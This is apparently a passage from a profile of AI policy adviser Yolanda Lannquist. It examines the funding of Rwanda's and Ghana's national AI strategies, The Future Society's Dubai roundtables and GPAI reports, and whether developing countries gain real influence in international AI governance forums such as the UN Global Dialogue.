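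The most damaging criticism is that the strategies get too little support after launch. Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025), a survey of 20 countries, found few strategies with budgets, laws or monitoring. Officials from 12 African countries described similar problems at an OECD workshop in Nairobi in March 2026: tight public finances, falling aid and benefits that take years to appear. Rwanda's plan was better than most on paper, with costs, indicators and a named institution for each activity, but it still lacked funding.

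Supporters of Ghana's new strategy think it will avoid this problem. MyJoyOnline's *How September's Pan-African AI Summit amplifies Ghana's AI ambitions* (2026) contrasts it with African digital strategies that are "long on rhetoric and short on resourcing". Ahiabenu (2026), in *Ghana's new AI Strategy*, is more cautious and recalls a national communications policy from the 1990s that "did not see the light of day". The caution seems justified. Ghana has promised far more than Rwanda had in 2023, but the promises were only months old in late 2026, and whether Ghana keeps them depends on how much money the finance ministry releases each year.

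### What an adviser can answer for

Advisers can be held responsible for the quality of their diagnosis and for whether a plan suits the country's means. Rwanda's 2023 policy identified skills, computing power and data as the enablers of AI, and that diagnosis holds up well. In 2026, Ingabire named all three among five problems for the new agency, along with slow implementation and a lack of investment.

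The plan was much less suited to Rwanda's means. With so little money secured, the government needed a short list of priorities, but it got dozens of activities that depended on a new office. Lannquist's team shares responsibility for that if it proposed the full list. But ministries also like to see their own projects in a national plan, and no public record shows who added what.

Only the governments could provide money, staff and legal authority. The advisers in Rwanda recommended a coordinating office but could not make other ministries follow its lead. The advisers in Ghana did not control the election or the cabinet's timetable, and the reuse of the eight pillars suggests that the delay had little to do with the draft's quality. Without a text that identifies The Future Society's recommendations for Tunisia, nobody outside the project can tell whether the government there ignored good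 advice or had sound reasons to start again.

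## What has she contributed to international AI governance, and what does she say about the Global South?

Lannquist has a much smaller record in international AI governance than in national strategies. The Future Society did more in this field, helping to run meetings in Dubai and working on reports for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that commissions expert work on responsible AI. The published credits for those projects don't include her.

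### The Dubai roundtables

The first Global Governance of AI Roundtable took place on 10 February 2018 at the World Government Summit, an annual meeting in Dubai. Omar bin Sultan Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister of state for AI, was the official host. Almost 100 scientists, officials, executives and investors came from more than 20 countries, according to The Future Society's *UAE Hosts World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI* (2018). They discussed AI governance in general and the use of AI in transport, healthcare, energy, finance and law.

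The Future Society gave two accounts of its role. In the February press release, it said it had been "invited to contribute" to the organisation. Later that year, it proposed a panel for the Internet Governance Forum. In the panel description, *Maturing efficient processes for global governance of AI* (2018), it wrote that it had "led the organisation" on a commission from the minister. It had also given him a report and an action plan for a recurring global platform on AI governance.

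The second roundtable, in February 2019, drew 250 people. It had no panels or keynote speeches, according to The Future Society's *Areas for Future Action in Responsible AI*, a late-2020 report that profiles the event. Preparation took six months. Partners such as the OECD and UNESCO held their own meetings over two days, and then everyone joined one day of breakout sessions. The 14 expert groups worked in subcommittees on subjects including explainable AI, geopolitics and AI adoption in developing countries.

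The fullest account of the ideas that came out of it is by Marek Havrda, a policy director at the company GoodAI who chaired the subcommittee on gradual economic and social change. In *Takeaways from the World Government Summit 2019*, Havrda (2019) called for a "CERN for AI", a joint international project, modelled on the European physics laboratory, to build AI with general abilities, and for agreements on how to share the benefits. His subcommittee discussed a "tax on attention", which would charge companies according to how much time users spend on their products. The official recommendations may have differed from Havrda's takeaways.

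The organisers wanted the roundtable to become the world's authoritative forum on AI governance. They postponed the 2020 meeting because of Covid-19, and The Future Society's listing on Idealist mentions only the 2018 and 2019 editions. Even before the pandemic, they struggled with funding and with getting AI developers interested in policy.

None of these accounts mentions Lannquist. The Future Society describes the 2019 core team as four people from France, India, Belgium and the UK or Singapore. Lannquist is Turkish-American, so she probably wasn't one of them. She could have been among the 20 or so volunteers, or have worked on one of the 14 background papers. One paper covered cybersecurity, the subject of both her signed texts. Cyrus Hodes, who directed The Future Society's AI Initiative at the time of the first roundtable, later co-wrote one of those texts with her, which makes a connection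 plausible, though still a guess.

### The GPAI reports

Fourteen countries and the European Union founded GPAI in June 2020. The founders included India and Mexico but no African country. GPAI's working group on responsible AI, led by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Raja Chatila, asked The Future Society to survey the field in time for the first plenary that December.

The team had about two months. It started with existing inventories of AI principles and its own earlier research, then searched for initiatives in badly underrepresented countries and asked working group members for more. An "initiative" could be almost any deliberate attempt to influence how people develop or use AI, from a law to a regular conference. By 11 November 2020 the catalogue held 214 initiatives from 38 countries and regions. Of these, 120 dealt with ethics, 117 with governance and 52 with applied projects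 for social good, and some belonged to more than one category.

More than 58 percent of the initiatives came from Europe and North America. Africa accounted for 1.4 percent, which works out at three initiatives.

The type of work differed too. Emerging and developing economies, excluding China, produced 19 initiatives, 14 of them applied projects. One was Open Kinyarwanda, in which Rwandan volunteers built an open collection of voice data in their language. The same economies produced only about 3 percent of the initiatives on ethics and governance.

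The Future Society acknowledged that its team's backgrounds and languages had probably affected the percentages, and that its coverage of African, Arabic and South-East Asian initiatives still had significant gaps. The team could easily have missed a project documented only in Arabic or Swahili. The African figure is therefore too uncertain to use as a measurement, though the regional gap is so wide that a better search would probably have narrowed it without closing it. The field has since grown. Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* draws on a database that held 734 initiatives from 78 countries and regional organisations in 2024. The two collections define their contents differently, so their totals can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

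To find the most promising initiatives, the team then scored each one from 0 to 5 for its fit with GPAI's aims and from 0 to 5 for diversity, and kept the 64 that scored at least 7 out of 10. A second round added scores for effectiveness and maturity, and 35 initiatives scored more than 15 out of 20. Removing near-duplicates left 30.

One of the 30 was the Global Governance of AI Roundtable, which The Future Society had helped to organise. The entry names the World Government Summit as the responsible organisation and mentions The Future Society only in a list of "key institutes", so a reader who didn't already know about its role would miss the conflict of interest.

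The report ends with nine recommendations to GPAI in four areas:

| Area | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Pressing global issues | Choose priorities systematically, using the UN's development goals; set up expert committees on issues such as social media, education and climate change |
| Measurable impact | Agree on common definitions and measurements; develop a method for assessing impact |
| Stronger links between initiatives | Set up a committee on governance; coordinate existing work; help policymakers build expertise |
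| Diversity and inclusion | Spread good practice; work with bodies such as UNESCO to collect input from marginalised groups and the Global South |

The modest advice on inclusion is that GPAI should invite underrepresented regions to share their "concerns, priorities, and solutions". Neither of the two recommendations in that area includes admitting more developing countries or giving them a say in GPAI's budget and agenda.

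A companion report, GPAI's *Responsible AI in Pandemic Response*, used a similar method for Covid-19. The Future Society won a public tender for the work and started in October 2020. It found 93 initiatives, scored the 84 that were tools or platforms, and shortlisted 36. Their developers complained of slow data-protection procedures and incomplete data, and many people did not trust the tools. The team recommended a global framework for governing health data, a central portal for researchers, work on public acceptance of AI tools and treatments, and small task forces to start this work.

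GPAI acted on some of this advice. The Future Society had proposed a committee on AI for drug discovery, and in 2021 GPAI ran a project on the subject. It also commissioned a new catalogue of pandemic tools, for which The Future Society identified 66 AI systems, according to GPAI's *AI and Pandemic Response Working Group* (2021). GPAI's experts worked with The Future Society to shortlist 26 of these, and chose 11 as candidates for partnerships. The plan for 2022 was to pick the one to three that would gain most from support.

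The choice of systems was a poor match for the need. The subgroup's co-chairs began their 2021 report by pointing out that less than 1 percent of people in low-income countries had been vaccinated, yet at least two of the 11 systems covered only the United States. One tracked hospital occupancy and the other combined pandemic data. No member of the subgroup came from an African institution. The drug discovery project paid more attention to poorer countries and recommended that governments secure low prices for those countries on any resulting medicines.

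Lannquist isn't among the eight Future Society staff and advisers credited in either of the 2020 reports, and the 2021 report doesn't name her. She was working on Rwanda's strategy for at least part of that time, which may fully explain her absence. Niki Iliadis, who now leads The Future Society's international work, managed the first GPAI project.

GPAI has since combined its work with the OECD's. The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat from the beginning, according to the OECD's *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI’s Pandemic Response*.

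### Her OECD expert groups

Lannquist has a confirmed international role of her own at the OECD, in its groups on AI risk and accountability and on AI incidents, which are cases where AI systems cause harm or nearly do. Her writing on cybersecurity is relevant to both groups.

Her OECD profile, *Yolanda Lannquist*, doesn't give the date she joined either group or describe her contributions. Membership shows that the OECD considers her qualified, but it doesn't make a group's conclusions hers. The profile mentions no submission to the G7 or the UN. She may still have worked on one, since organisations often submit such documents without naming the staff who wrote them.

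### What she has said about inclusion

Lannquist hasn't signed a text on the Global South. Her clearest recorded statement on inclusion is her 2022 remark that affordable internet access and smartphones are important. The remark concerns people within a country, who can't benefit from AI if they can't get online.

In her other relevant talk, at the 2020 Internet Governance Forum, she presented the Rwandan project. The phrase "more to gain, more to lose" in the programme comes from The Future Society's unsigned description of its work, so it can't be quoted as her opinion.

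According to the description on the Internet Governance Forum site, better connectivity, more data and greater computing power were driving rapid progress in AI, but most markets had barely begun to use it. Developing countries therefore had a "window of opportunity" and needed to keep up. They could use AI to address pressing social and economic problems, although it might also worsen some risks to society.

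The claim about gains is easy to accept, since a country with few doctors could benefit more from a good diagnostic tool than a country with plenty. The claim about losses needs more support, because every country faces risks from AI and the description doesn't explain why poorer countries face larger ones. One good reason is that their regulators usually have less money to check AI systems, most of which come from abroad. The description was also partly an advertisement for The Future Society's new advisory programme.

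The 2022 remark and the 2020 description both treat the AI divide mainly as a gap in the ability to use AI. Lannquist's views on the ability to govern AI are harder to find. Her career suggests that she thinks governments should build their own capacity, but she has made no known statement on how much power developing countries should have in international forums.

### Do developing countries get influence, or only a seat?

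The best current test is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in 2026. The Dialogue came out of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement that also led to a new international scientific panel on AI. Every African state belongs to the UN, so the Dialogue started with a much broader membership than GPAI did.

Its task is limited, however. According to the UN transcript, the speaker who opened one of the thematic sessions said that no government, company or international organisation could keep up with AI alone, and that participants should "identify what works" and help spread good practices. Exchanging good practices could help a ministry writing its first AI rules, but it doesn't oblige a company to change a product or a rich country to share computing power.

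Civil society groups could contribute before the meeting. TEDIC, a digital rights organisation in Paraguay, sent detailed recommendations through a coalition led by a research centre in Delhi and the Global Network Initiative. Sequera Buzarquis, in *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, describes existing AI rules as insufficient and non-binding, and says the spread of the technology is deepening inequalities of power between North and South. TEDIC's participation shows that a group far from the main centres of AI could get its proposals to the UN. Those proposals would count as influence only if they changed something governments do, and it is too early to expect much evidence of that.

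A seat at an international forum may bring little influence, for practical reasons. Trisha Ray of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, described several at the Carnegie Council's *Meaningful Inclusivity in Governing the AI Revolution* (2021). She said international forums favour participants with the most resources, because attending regularly takes money and infrastructure, and that the language of the proceedings can be another barrier. People who can keep attending then have more control over the agenda.

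The problem gets worse as forums multiply. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* describes a "tsunami" of policy initiatives from governments, international bodies and ad hoc coalitions since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. A large foreign ministry can send specialists to all the important forums, but a small country may have only a handful of officials who understand AI, and it needs them at home.

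Organisers can also overlook whole regions without meaning to. The Future Society promised diversity on its 2018 panel about the global governance of AI, with speakers from China, the Emirates and Western Europe. All five belonged to the UN's Asia-Pacific or Western European group, so none came from the African or Latin American groups. Tech Policy Press' *Global Goals, Local Realities* proposes an advisory group for the UN Dialogue that would include Indigenous peoples, linguistic minorities and experts from the Global South, selected through open regional processes. This would bring in people whom governments often leave out, but their advice could still be ignored.

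Narayanan and Danish (2026) give a more hopeful example in *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact*. They argue that the India-AI Impact Summit showed how developing countries' priorities can become part of global discussions, and they want the UN Dialogue to build on it. India is a special case, though, because it has a huge market and a large technology industry, and could host its own summit. Rwanda or Ghana would find it much harder to set the agenda this way unless they acted with other African states.

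A report from Fudan University in Shanghai makes the strongest case against relying on consultation. It argues that inclusion depends more on "capability provision" than on formal participation. Developing countries are easy to add to a list of signatories, but they also need to be able to evaluate AI models and regulate what their governments buy. The report proposes international funding for this, along with contracts that don't lock a country into one supplier. These proposals would give governments some bargaining power, because a ministry that can test a product has grounds to reject it or demand changes, whether or not it was consulted about global principles.

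Consultation still matters because governments need a way to say which capabilities they lack. Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that many leaders see inclusion as a "crucial first step". So far the UN Dialogue has offered developing countries a seat and a chance to be heard, but little that would force others to respond. Lannquist's work on national strategies could do more for these countries' influence if it leaves them with officials who can judge AI systems themselves. That requires funding for the plans, and a lack of funding was the main weakness of Rwanda's.
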